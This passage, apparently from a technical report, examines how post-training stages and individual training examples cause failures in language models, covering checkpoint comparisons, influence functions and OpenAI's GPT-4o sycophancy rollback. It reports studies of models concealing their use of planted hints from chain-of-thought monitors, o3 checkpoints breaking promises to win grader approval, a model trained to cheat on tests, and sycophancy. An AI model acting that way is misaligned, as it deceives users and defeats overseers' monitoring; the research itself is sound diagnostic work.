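Dividing an effect between stages is even harder in real training. In the invented example, both orders end at the same model. Swapping DPO and reinforcement learning generally produces a different model, so the two orders no longer share a total effect to divide between the stages.

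*Olmo 3* (2025) tests how much the starting checkpoint matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developers ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model, once from its SFT checkpoint and once from a checkpoint that had also gone through DPO. The run from the DPO checkpoint consistently ended with better scores. The developers suggest that RLVR mostly teaches a model to give on the first try the answers it could already find in several tries, so its results depend on what the model could already do after the earlier stages. But the better final scores don't prove that RLVR added more, since DPO had already improved the model. The two runs also trained on different data, because the developers filtered the RLVR prompts separately for each starting point.

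### Five training sequences

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of a training stage from what the model had already learned. They built training sets from survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently, and varied the share of examples that gave one group's answers from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models along five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

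Their main measure is *amplification*. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's answers agree with Democrats on 85% of the questions, amplification is 15 points. The table averages their results over three pairs of groups, divided by party, education and religion.

| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
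| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. However, those rows also differ in which method received the lopsided data, because every stage except the last trained on an even mix of opinions.

Holding the last stage fixed gives a cleaner comparison. When GRPO trains on the lopsided data, an earlier DPO stage on balanced data cuts amplification from 11.7 to 3.5 points in Llama and from 12.8 to 4.0 in OLMo-2. In Qwen, it raises amplification from 2.1 to 5.6 points, with increases for all three pairs of groups. The effect of the same GRPO stage therefore depends on the earlier training, and whether that training reduces or increases amplification depends on the base model.

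Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that the eight answers it samples for GRPO are mostly the same. These answers then earn the same reward, so the model learns little from GRPO. This explanation fits Llama and OLMo-2 but not Qwen.

The ranking of the sequences also depends on how the models are scored. The table counts only each model's most probable answer. Scoring with the full probabilities reduced amplification for every sequence, most of all for SFT alone, and the team warns that the ranking may change. On survey questions outside the training data, the models were generally less lopsided than the data.

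A second experiment tested whether the last stage could undo a preference learned earlier. The team trained eleven SFT checkpoints of each model on different mixes of opinions. The Llama checkpoints ranged from never siding with Democrats to siding with them 99% of the time. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of opinions could bring every checkpoint to an even split. DPO on an even mix left the checkpoints close to where they had started, and canceling an extreme preference with DPO required a clear majority of opposing opinions.

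When both DPO and GRPO followed the initial SFT, some checkpoints never reached an even split with any mix in the last stage. With GRPO last, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo-2's. With DPO last, it happened to 3 of Llama's, 7 of Qwen's and none of OLMo-2's. The order made little difference for Llama, but it determined whether most of the OLMo-2 checkpoints could reach an even split.

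SFT's ability to overwrite earlier training may come more from its learning rate than from the method, because the team set that rate forty times as high as the one for DPO and GRPO. Developers often use smaller updates in later stages, so the result may still describe real pipelines, but it does not establish that imitation itself has this effect.

Two checkpoints with the same score can also behave differently if their training histories differ. The team took Llama checkpoints that sided with Democrats after two stages and prompted them to disregard their instructions and pick the Republican answer. Checkpoints that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14% for those that had already sided with Democrats and 2% for those that had sided with Republicans. Measuring the preference after each stage would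 miss this difference, because the score doesn't capture everything the model retains from earlier training.

### Habits that outlast later stages

Comparing checkpoints is more informative when researchers know what an early stage taught the model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd habits of the model Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in its SFT data. About 250 prompts in that data ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the example answers correct the mistake. The finished model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did invent it.

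The team tested this explanation by retraining. Removing the false-invention prompts, or adding prompts about true inventions with correct answers, reduced the false denials. Removing the larger dataset that contained the false-invention prompts, about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users, also reduced them. The habit therefore depended on a combination of data even within SFT.

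Murray and colleagues tracked three such habits through Tülu 3's SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they added the habit's trigger to ordinary prompts and measured how much the behavior increased. For one habit, they translated short English questions into Malay and measured how much more often the answers were very short. The habits generally persisted, but the later stages strengthened some and weakened others, and the team found no simple way to predict which.

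Tülu 3 had learned to answer mathematics problems formatted in LaTeX, a typesetting language, by writing code for a Python library and inventing the output, without being able to run the code. Adding LaTeX to problems increased this behavior by 50% and lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics did not remove the behavior, even though it rewards only correct answers.

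The retraining gives good grounds for tracing the false denials to the SFT data. Later stages also affect how strong a habit is in the finished model, but the evidence on their effect is thinner. The retraining experiments did not include full reinforcement-learning pipelines, so they don't establish whether a habit removed at SFT would come back after DPO. The team's search tool also searches only SFT data, so it would still return an SFT source if the preference pairs encouraged the same habit.

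### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to four checkpoints of the Tülu 3 lineage. They counted *confident hallucinations*, which are wrong answers to which a model gives an average probability of at least 95% per token. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, share of all questions | Errors among confident answers |
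|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Confident errors increased at every stage, but which stage contributed most depends on whether the increase is measured in absolute or proportional terms. DPO added the most errors, with 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. SFT caused the largest proportional increase, multiplying the errors by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR. Much of the increase comes from a general rise in confidence. Over the three stages, the number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, but the chance that a confident answer was wrong only about tripled.

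The first step is the least certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same base model has 38 confident errors instead of 63, which would make SFT's multiplier 6.8. Base and chat models also normally receive differently formatted prompts, so the prompt can differ between them as well as the parameters.

Huang and colleagues tested the prompt's effect on three other pairs of models and concluded that the parameters account for most of the overconfidence. Their numbers only partly support this. The Llama-3-8B chat model made 637 confident errors with its usual chat format and 108 with a bare question, compared with 18 for the base model. Removing the chat format eliminated about 85% of this increase for Llama-3-8B and about half of the increase for Mistral-7B.

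A second lineage, built on Mistral-7B, shows that changes in the error count between stages can be misleading. Its confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to answer length. The SFT model replied in sentences, and freely chosen words such as "the" and "official" pulled its average probability below the 95% threshold, even though its uncertainty about the first token had fallen by 37%. But length can't fully explain the pattern, because the DPO model's answers were about three times as long as the SFT model's and still passed the threshold much more often. DPO must also have made the model surer of its wording.

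The DPO loss always rewards a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the team also tested a version of DPO that caps the gap. After eight passes through the data, ordinary DPO had produced 2,409 confident errors and the capped version 1,559. After a single pass, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. Unlimited widening therefore explains much of the damage from prolonged training, but the experiment does little to explain what an ordinary, short DPO stage adds.

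### Following and concealing hints

Two parts of the same behavior can change in different directions between checkpoints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted a wrong answer as a hint in the text around a question. They measured how often a model switched to that answer and how often, after switching, its written reasoning failed to mention the hint. They tested four OLMo-3 checkpoints on 100 questions that all four could usually answer correctly without a hint.

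The model followed hints most often after SFT, but it was also most open about doing so at that stage. It often worked out the correct answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and described following the hint anyway. After DPO, the model followed fewer hints but concealed a larger share of those it followed. RLVR reduced hint-following again and left the rate of concealment about the same. An investigator comparing these checkpoints would attribute both the initial drop in hint-following and the rise in concealment to DPO.

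The apparent deterioration could partly be a selection effect, because the concealment rate covers only the cases in which the model follows the hint. Suppose that in 1,000 trials the SFT model follows 400 hints and conceals its use of 100 of them. If the only effect of DPO is that the model stops following 200 of the hints it had openly acknowledged, the concealment rate rises from 25% to 50%, although the model still conceals only 100.

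The transcripts also suggest that after DPO, the model tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own finding. Writing out its reasoning protected it much less from the hint than at the other stages. Dhoot and colleagues limit their claims to one model family and treat the base model's result as weak evidence.

### Checkpoints within one reinforcement-learning run

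Comparing checkpoints from a single stage avoids part of the order problem, because they all share the same starting model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared checkpoints from one run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, without safety training. It tested whether the model was learning to seek high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its answers.

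A model that wants the grader's approval and a model that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so observing ordinary behavior would not distinguish them. The team therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

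| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. They used 14 coding evaluations and documents about harmless matters of style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, but its sensitivity stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. A general improvement in learning from documents should have raised both.

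The comparison supports attributing the change to this run, but all the run's checkpoints share the same starting model, tasks and graders. Another starting model might have learned something else from the same rewards. The team has separate evidence that the rewarded behavior matters. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

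### A disputed case: loss of diversity

Chat models give less varied answers than the base models they come from, and researchers disagree about why. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this loss of variety with the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model that split its probability evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4.

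On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Perhaps DPO removed more from the larger model because SFT had left more to remove, but two models are too few to tell. In a third pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17, so SFT accounted for about nine tenths of the total reduction.

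Two papers from 2025 focus on the later stages. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the loss of diversity to *typicality bias* in preference data, labelers' tendency to favor text that feels familiar. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes it to the training objective. The formula for the optimal policy shows how the two explanations fit together.

Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the starting policy tells a familiar joke 60% of the time and an unusual one 40% of the time. Typicality bias can enter the reward as a bonus of α times the logarithm of a response's starting probability. At the optimum,

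new odds = (old odds)^(1 + α/β) × e^(difference in quality / β)

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty, so a lower β means stronger optimization. The table gives the share of familiar jokes after training.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good jokes, no bias | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Equally good jokes, α = 0.1 | 61% | 69% | 92% |
| Familiar joke better by 0.1 points, no bias | 62% | 80% | 99.6% |

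In the middle row, the loss of variety requires both typicality bias and strong optimization, so the two explanations combine. The last row supports the case against the objective, because a small, real difference in quality is enough to eliminate the unusual joke even if the labelers have no bias. The first row limits that case, because the objective doesn't narrow the choice when rewards are equal, though it doesn't even out a lopsided starting policy either.

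The two explanations differ mainly in the remedy they imply. Correcting the labels would restore the 60% in the middle row but would not help in the last one. A larger β would help in both rows but would reduce the improvement wherever quality really differs. An experiment that varied typicality bias and β separately could measure how much each matters in practice. The third pipeline also included an iterative version of DPO, which preserved some of the variety that ordinary DPO lost. But Yang and colleagues suggest that it did so by refreshing both the reference policy and the preference data, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

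Neither explanation covers the loss of diversity at SFT, which uses no preference pairs and no KL penalty. Some of the narrowness may come from pretraining. The branching factor of the base model Llama-3-70B also dropped when a small chat model supplied single words wherever the base model was unsure. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow ways of answering already exist after pretraining, and that later training steers the model into them.

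SFT can also increase the loss attributed to the next stage in a checkpoint comparison. In the example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, preference training raises the share of familiar jokes from 60% to 69%. If SFT had already raised that share to 80%, preference training with the same labelers and β would raise it to 94%. The increase attributed to preference training would then be 14 points instead of 9.

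## Tracing failures to individual training examples

Comparing checkpoints can tie a change in behavior to a training stage, but a stage may use 100,000 examples. To find the ones responsible, a developer could remove one example, repeat the training and see what changes. Checking every example this way would take 100,000 training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the results of those runs from a single trained model. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

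### The formula

Influence functions answer a slightly different question: how fast would an outcome change if one example counted a little more in training? Suppose training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss over n examples, and f is the outcome of interest, such as the loss on a test question. Extra weight on example z changes f at the rate

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

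The last term, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how much that loss changes with each parameter. Training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the push by the inverse of H gives the resulting change in the parameters, which is small in directions that the training data constrain tightly and large in directions that they don't. The first term, ∇f, converts that change into a change in the outcome. Removing z takes away a weight of 1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence divided by n, with the sign reversed.

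The simplest case is a model with one parameter, fitted to ten numbers by minimizing half the average squared error. The best value is the mean. If the mean is 2 and one number is 11, the gradient for that number is 2 − 11 = −9, H is 1, and the influence on the parameter is 9. The formula predicts that removing the 11 will lower the parameter by 9/10 = 0.9. The actual drop is 1, because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to a complete removal.

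Nobody can compute H for a large model. With 42 million trainable parameters, it would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. It may not even have an inverse, since training usually stops short of an exact minimum. Researchers therefore use approximations. EK-FAC treats the layers separately and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. DataInf needs only dot products between the gradients of different examples. TracIn leaves out H altogether and adds up, over the steps or checkpoints of a training run,

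learning rate × (∇f · ∇ℓ(z))

If f is a loss, this value is positive when a training step on z also lowers f. Each approximation adds error, but we can't measure how much on a large language model because the exact calculation requires too much compute.

### Two bad examples that each look harmless

Even an exact calculation of one training example's effect can mislead when another example does the same damage. In a hypothetical case, a reward model's training data contain two nearly identical pairs in which labelers wrongly chose flattery. Each pair adds one point to the score of a flattering answer, and removing both would leave the honest answer half a point ahead. The starting policy writes both answers equally often, and training reaches the optimal policy for a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1.

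| Bad pairs in the data | Flattering answer's lead | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 points | 99.99997% |
| Either one | 0.5 points | 99.3% |
| Neither | −0.5 points | 0.7% |

Removing either pair alone lowers the rate of flattery by 0.7 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 99 points. A developer who tests the pairs separately would therefore judge both harmless. The influence function underestimates even the small effect of removing one pair, predicting a drop of about 0.0003 points. It measures the slope at the finished model, where flattery is so common that slightly weakening the preference for it barely changes the rate.

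The result depends on the choice of f. If the developer measures influence on the flattering answer's lead instead of on behavior, each pair has an influence of one point, and the two influences add up to the true effect of removing both. The earlier examples of interaction depended on scale in the same way. In a real reward model, even the effects on the lead would not add up exactly, because the remaining pair has more influence once the other is removed.

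### Finding biased labels in a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measured the influence of training examples on the reward model. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Before training, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers in another.

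The outcome f was the reward model's loss on a small validation set with the opposite tendency. For length, the set contained 2,629 pairs in which the chosen answer was helpful and short, and for sycophancy, 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. A training pair that raised this loss was suspect. Min and colleagues made the calculation practical by training only a small set of added parameters and compressing each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

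Detection was measured by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other methods that score each pair. Influence functions also found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did at the same false alarm rate.

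The team then applied the length test to the original, unflipped human labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The method therefore finds real errors, although the reviewers agreed with the original label on 38 of the suspicious pairs and called the other 15 ties.

Detection depends heavily on the validation set. Fifty examples were enough, but the area under the curve fell to 0.62 when they came from a different preference dataset. An investigator also has to suspect a length bias before building a set that exposes one, so the method is more useful for testing a suspected cause than for explaining an unfamiliar failure.

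In a second experiment, simulated labelers judged answers by weighing correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A non-expert labeler used influence scores to adjust its weights toward an expert's. Agreement between their labels rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the resulting reward model rose by only 2.2%.

The main experiments stop at the reward model, as SEAL's did. The highest-ranked suspect pair could still have no noticeable effect on the assistant, for instance if the starting policy almost never writes the favored kind of answer.

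### Scoring the data of each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used influence functions and compared checkpoints. They trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. SFT trained the models to imitate the chosen answers, and PPO and DPO each started from the SFT model. The table gives the average change from the original model after PPO and after DPO.

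| Aspect | What the test measures | Change | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | No clear change | – |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with biased statements | 150% more | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Failure to recognize wrong actions | 31% better | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower | SFT |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the model should protect | 12% more | PPO or DPO |

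Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to how each stage uses the data. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, about 5.7% of which were highly toxic. PPO and DPO rely on comparisons between chosen and rejected answers, and they favor less toxic answers because more of the rejected ones (8.6%) were highly toxic. If this explanation is right, the same example can make the model more toxic at one stage and less toxic at another, so no single score can describe its effect on the finished model.

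Li and colleagues scored the examples separately for each stage. For SFT and DPO, they calculated influence using the loss that each stage minimizes. They couldn't do this for PPO, so they used the reward model's loss. The PPO scores therefore measure how preference pairs affected the reward model's judgment of the policy's responses, but not how those judgments changed the policy.

A stage's *contribution score* is the average influence of its examples divided by the largest influence of any single example. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the stage's examples, on average, pushed towards the change that occurred.

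| | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical bias, Pythia-6.9B | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Stereotypical bias, Llama-7B | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Privacy, Llama-7B | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Truthfulness, Pythia-6.9B | 0.021 | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-7B | 0.075 | 0.036 | −0.018 |

The first four rows match the checkpoint comparison, with SFT highest for bias and the later stages highest for privacy. Li and colleagues take this as support for their method. But each stage's score has its own divisor, so the scores are not shares of the failure. A stage in which 100 examples each have an influence of 1 gets a score of 1. A stage in which one example has an influence of 1,000 and the other 99 have none gets 0.01, although its total influence is ten times as large. This may be why SFT scores only 0.021 on truthfulness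 for Pythia-6.9B, where a few examples account for most of the influence.

Li and colleagues also computed the scores on an approximation of the trained model. They compressed the change training had made to each layer into a much simpler matrix, because DataInf is more accurate on models with few trained parameters. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples would be a better test of the scores than their agreement with the checkpoints.

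### From pretraining through fine-tuning

A separate score for each stage ignores how one stage affects the next. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) works out this connection for a model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. In the easier case, fine-tuning freezes the pretrained parameters and trains only new layers on top. A pretraining example then affects a prediction both through the frozen parameters and through the new layers that adapt to them. Chen and colleagues calculate both effects and add them.

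Fine-tuning a chat assistant normally updates all the parameters, which is the harder case because the pretrained parameters are only a starting point. If fine-tuning had a single best solution and always found it, the starting point would make no difference and every pretraining example would have zero influence. In practice, fine-tuning tends to end near where it began. Chen and colleagues represent this tendency with an artificial penalty, of strength α, on the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters.

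Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended this approach to language models with billions of parameters. In the notation used above, and writing the penalty as (α/2) times the squared distance, the influence of a pretraining example z is

−α ∇f · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the pretraining and fine-tuning losses, and I is the identity matrix. The two terms on the right give the movement of the pretrained parameters, and the rest gives the share of that movement that remains after fine-tuning. With a single parameter, this share is α/(h + α), where h is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If α is 0.1, half of the movement remains when h is 0.1, and a tenth remains when h is 0.9.

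The formula thus contains an interaction between stages, because the same pretraining example has five times as much influence with one fine-tuning dataset as with the other. The influence also depends on the size of α, which researchers choose themselves because the real training objective contains no such penalty.

Chen and colleagues report that predicted and actual influence correlated well in their experiments. Bao and colleagues found that their multi-stage influence function traced facts to pretraining data better than a single-stage one did. Both teams studied pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning. Extending these methods to RLHF would require tracing a preference pair's effect through the reward model and its rewards to responses the policy has not yet generated.

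### Reinforcement learning changes its own data

Influence functions assume that changing the weight of one example leaves the other examples unchanged. This holds for SFT, and for DPO on a fixed dataset. But in reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it trains on. Suppose a flattering response earns a high reward in the first round, and the update raises the share of such responses from 10% to 12%. The second round then has more flattering responses to reinforce. Removing the original response would therefore change the data in every later round as well as the first update.

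In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by analyzing one round of PPO at a time, since the dataset of recorded responses or actions is fixed within a round. They score each record by how well its gradient agrees with a gradient that would raise the policy's expected reward. Their filtering method drops records with negative scores, trains on the rest, and uses the improved policy to collect the next batch.

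In simulated tasks such as navigation and driving, the most harmful records had inaccurate *advantage estimates*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average. In a small grid world, for example, some poor moves had strongly positive estimates. Filtering out harmful records reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20% to 67%. When a 2.7-billion-parameter language model was trained to be less toxic, filtering removed about half of the data and cut the total running time by roughly three quarters.

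These scores do not account for anything that happens after the round. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a negative score does not show that the final policy would have been better without the record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the missing counterfactual. They remove one use of one record, replay the rest of the training, let the changed policy collect its own data, and compare the final policies. Their estimator follows the resulting change in the parameters step by step:

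change after a step = A × change before the step + B × change at the start of the round

A represents the *optimization effect*, in which an altered policy responds differently to the same data, and B represents the *sampling effect*, in which it collects different data. In a simulated moon landing, some records looked harmful within their own round but improved the policy later.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained for two rounds with fresh data, and correlated the actual effects with the predicted ones. The table gives the results for two simulated walking robots.

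| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still too weak for me to blame a failure on a particular record. The sampling effect added almost nothing, which suggests that the circular dependence may not matter much. But the effect had only two rounds to build up, and the theoretical bound on its size assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time. Liu and colleagues caution that it may be larger in other settings. It could matter more in the loop that Gauthier and colleagues studied, where the reward model also retrains on the policy's outputs.

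Weak scores can still be useful for filtering. Liu and colleagues ran PPO for up to five rounds, removed the records with the worst scores, and repeated those rounds without them. Across six simulated tasks, this method matched ordinary PPO with an average of 42.8% fewer newly collected records. On the toxicity task, it trained more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as Hu's method.

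*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies local scores to language models that solve reasoning problems. Its method, I-PPO, compares the gradient of each response with the gradient from a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. It drops responses whose gradients point in the opposite direction and gives more weight to those whose gradients align most closely. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO was significantly better than all the baselines in 36 of 45 settings. Rho-1B, the smallest model, answered 46% of school mathematics problems correctly with I-PPO, compared with 40% with ordinary PPO.

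Among responses that reached the right answer, Shu and colleagues found that bad reasoning, such as wrong intermediate steps, was more common in those that I-PPO dropped. A reward for the final answer can't detect such errors. However, the worked solutions contain information that this reward lacks, so part of the improvement may come from better supervision. Dropping half of the responses at random gave worse results than I-PPO, so training on less data doesn't explain the gain.

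All three methods score examples that earlier stages helped to produce. Suppose one of them identifies a flattering response as harmful. The starting policy made that response likely, and the reward model overrated it. The score traces the harm to the training loop but doesn't show whether the policy or the reward model was responsible.

### Do failures originate in pretraining?

Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACE*, argue that many alignment failures come from what a model absorbed before anyone tried to align it. On their account, fine-tuning is a thin layer over contradictory "beliefs" from pretraining, and an adversarial prompt brings the unsafe ones back. Their framework, TraceAlign, searches an index of unsafe training documents for phrases that also occur in the model's answer. It then gives each matching phrase a *Belief Conflict Index*:

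index = −sum of log(frequency of each token in the training data)

The index measures a phrase's rarity and length. A phrase of only three tokens, each making up a thousandth of the training data, scores 20.7, above the threshold of 20 at which the filter refuses to answer. The formula doesn't compare the phrase with a safety policy or test whether the model holds a belief. Das and colleagues concede that the index may penalize rare but harmless phrases.

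On 5,200 adversarial prompts, three defenses together reduced OLMo-2's share of unsafe answers from 41.8% to 6.2%. The defenses were the filter, an extra penalty during DPO, and a check while the model writes. A filter that recognizes unsafe phrases would work wherever the model had learned them, so this reduction is weak evidence of where the failure began.

A matching phrase shows only that the text was in the indexed data. Showing that the text caused the answer would require removing it, retraining, and checking whether the answer changed. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the causal link between documents and answers remains unverified, and that TraceAlign does not distinguish pretraining text from text used in alignment training. The framework therefore cannot rule out later stages as the source of a failure unless the index separates the two kinds of text.

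The paper's own results show that later training stages have a large effect on unsafe answers. The rate of unsafe answers was 36.5% after RLHF, 41.8% after ordinary DPO, and 16.1% after DPO with the extra penalty. The penalty changed only fine-tuning, yet it cut the rate by more than 60% compared with ordinary DPO.

A model most likely learns dangerous technical details during pretraining, but fine-tuning strongly affects whether the assistant reveals them or refuses. Researchers could measure both effects in a two-by-two experiment by training small models with and without the unsafe documents, then fine-tuning each with and without the penalty.

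### What additive scores miss

Chen and colleagues calculate the influence of a group of examples by adding up the individual scores. This is correct for tiny changes in weight but can be badly wrong for removals. With the two flattering pairs, the sum is far too low because either pair is enough to cause the failure. When a failure needs two causes together, as in the report's first two-by-two table, the sum is too high. Hu and colleagues found that dropping every record with a negative score often worked less well than dropping only some of them, which they think is because the influences are not additive.

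An example's score also depends on settings outside the dataset. At β = 1, the reward model trained with both bad pairs would lead to flattering answers 82% of the time, and the influence function would predict a drop of 15 percentage points from removing one pair. With the same pairs and reward model at β = 0.1, flattery is nearly universal and the predicted drop is 0.0003 percentage points. If a developer averages such scores over many prompts, the average will mostly reflect prompts on which the model flatters only some of the time, because those on which it almost always flatters contribute almost nothing.

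Removing groups of similar examples would catch the two flattering pairs, since they look alike. It is less likely to catch a biased preference pair that does harm only in combination with an SFT example, because the two may share no words. Testing every possible pair among 100,000 examples would take about five billion training runs. Methods that divide the failure among training examples also miss other causes, such as the strength of the optimization. Weakening it removed most of the added flattery in that two-by-two table, but such a method would attribute none of the failure to the optimizer.

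## Investigations of failures in released models

The experiments described so far began with a known change, such as flipped labels or a new reward model, and measured its effects. When users complain about a released model, the developer has to work backwards from the behavior to its cause, and usually many changes could be responsible. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations. It attributed one failure to a combination of changes and the other to a single reward.

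### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

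OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in a short statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. To update ChatGPT, the company tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

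An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below an honest one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.6 points above the honest one. The starting policy gives the flattering answer 20% of the time, and training reaches the optimal policy for a KL penalty weight of 0.1.

| New signals | Flattering answer's lead | Flattering answers |
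|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 points | 0.001% |
| Either one | −0.4 points | 0.5% |
| Both | +0.2 points | 65% |

A developer who tested the two new signals separately would approve both. Nearly all of the 65% comes from the interaction between them when measured on the probability scale, though not on the log-odds scale. The primary reward is the same in every row, but the two new signals together outweigh it.

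However, one strong signal could produce the same model. If user ratings alone favored flattery by 1.2 points and the other changes had no effect on it, the updated model would also flatter 65% of the time. OpenAI's published evidence doesn't rule this out. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so its tests of the individual changes could have missed a sycophantic one, just as its final tests missed the sycophantic model.

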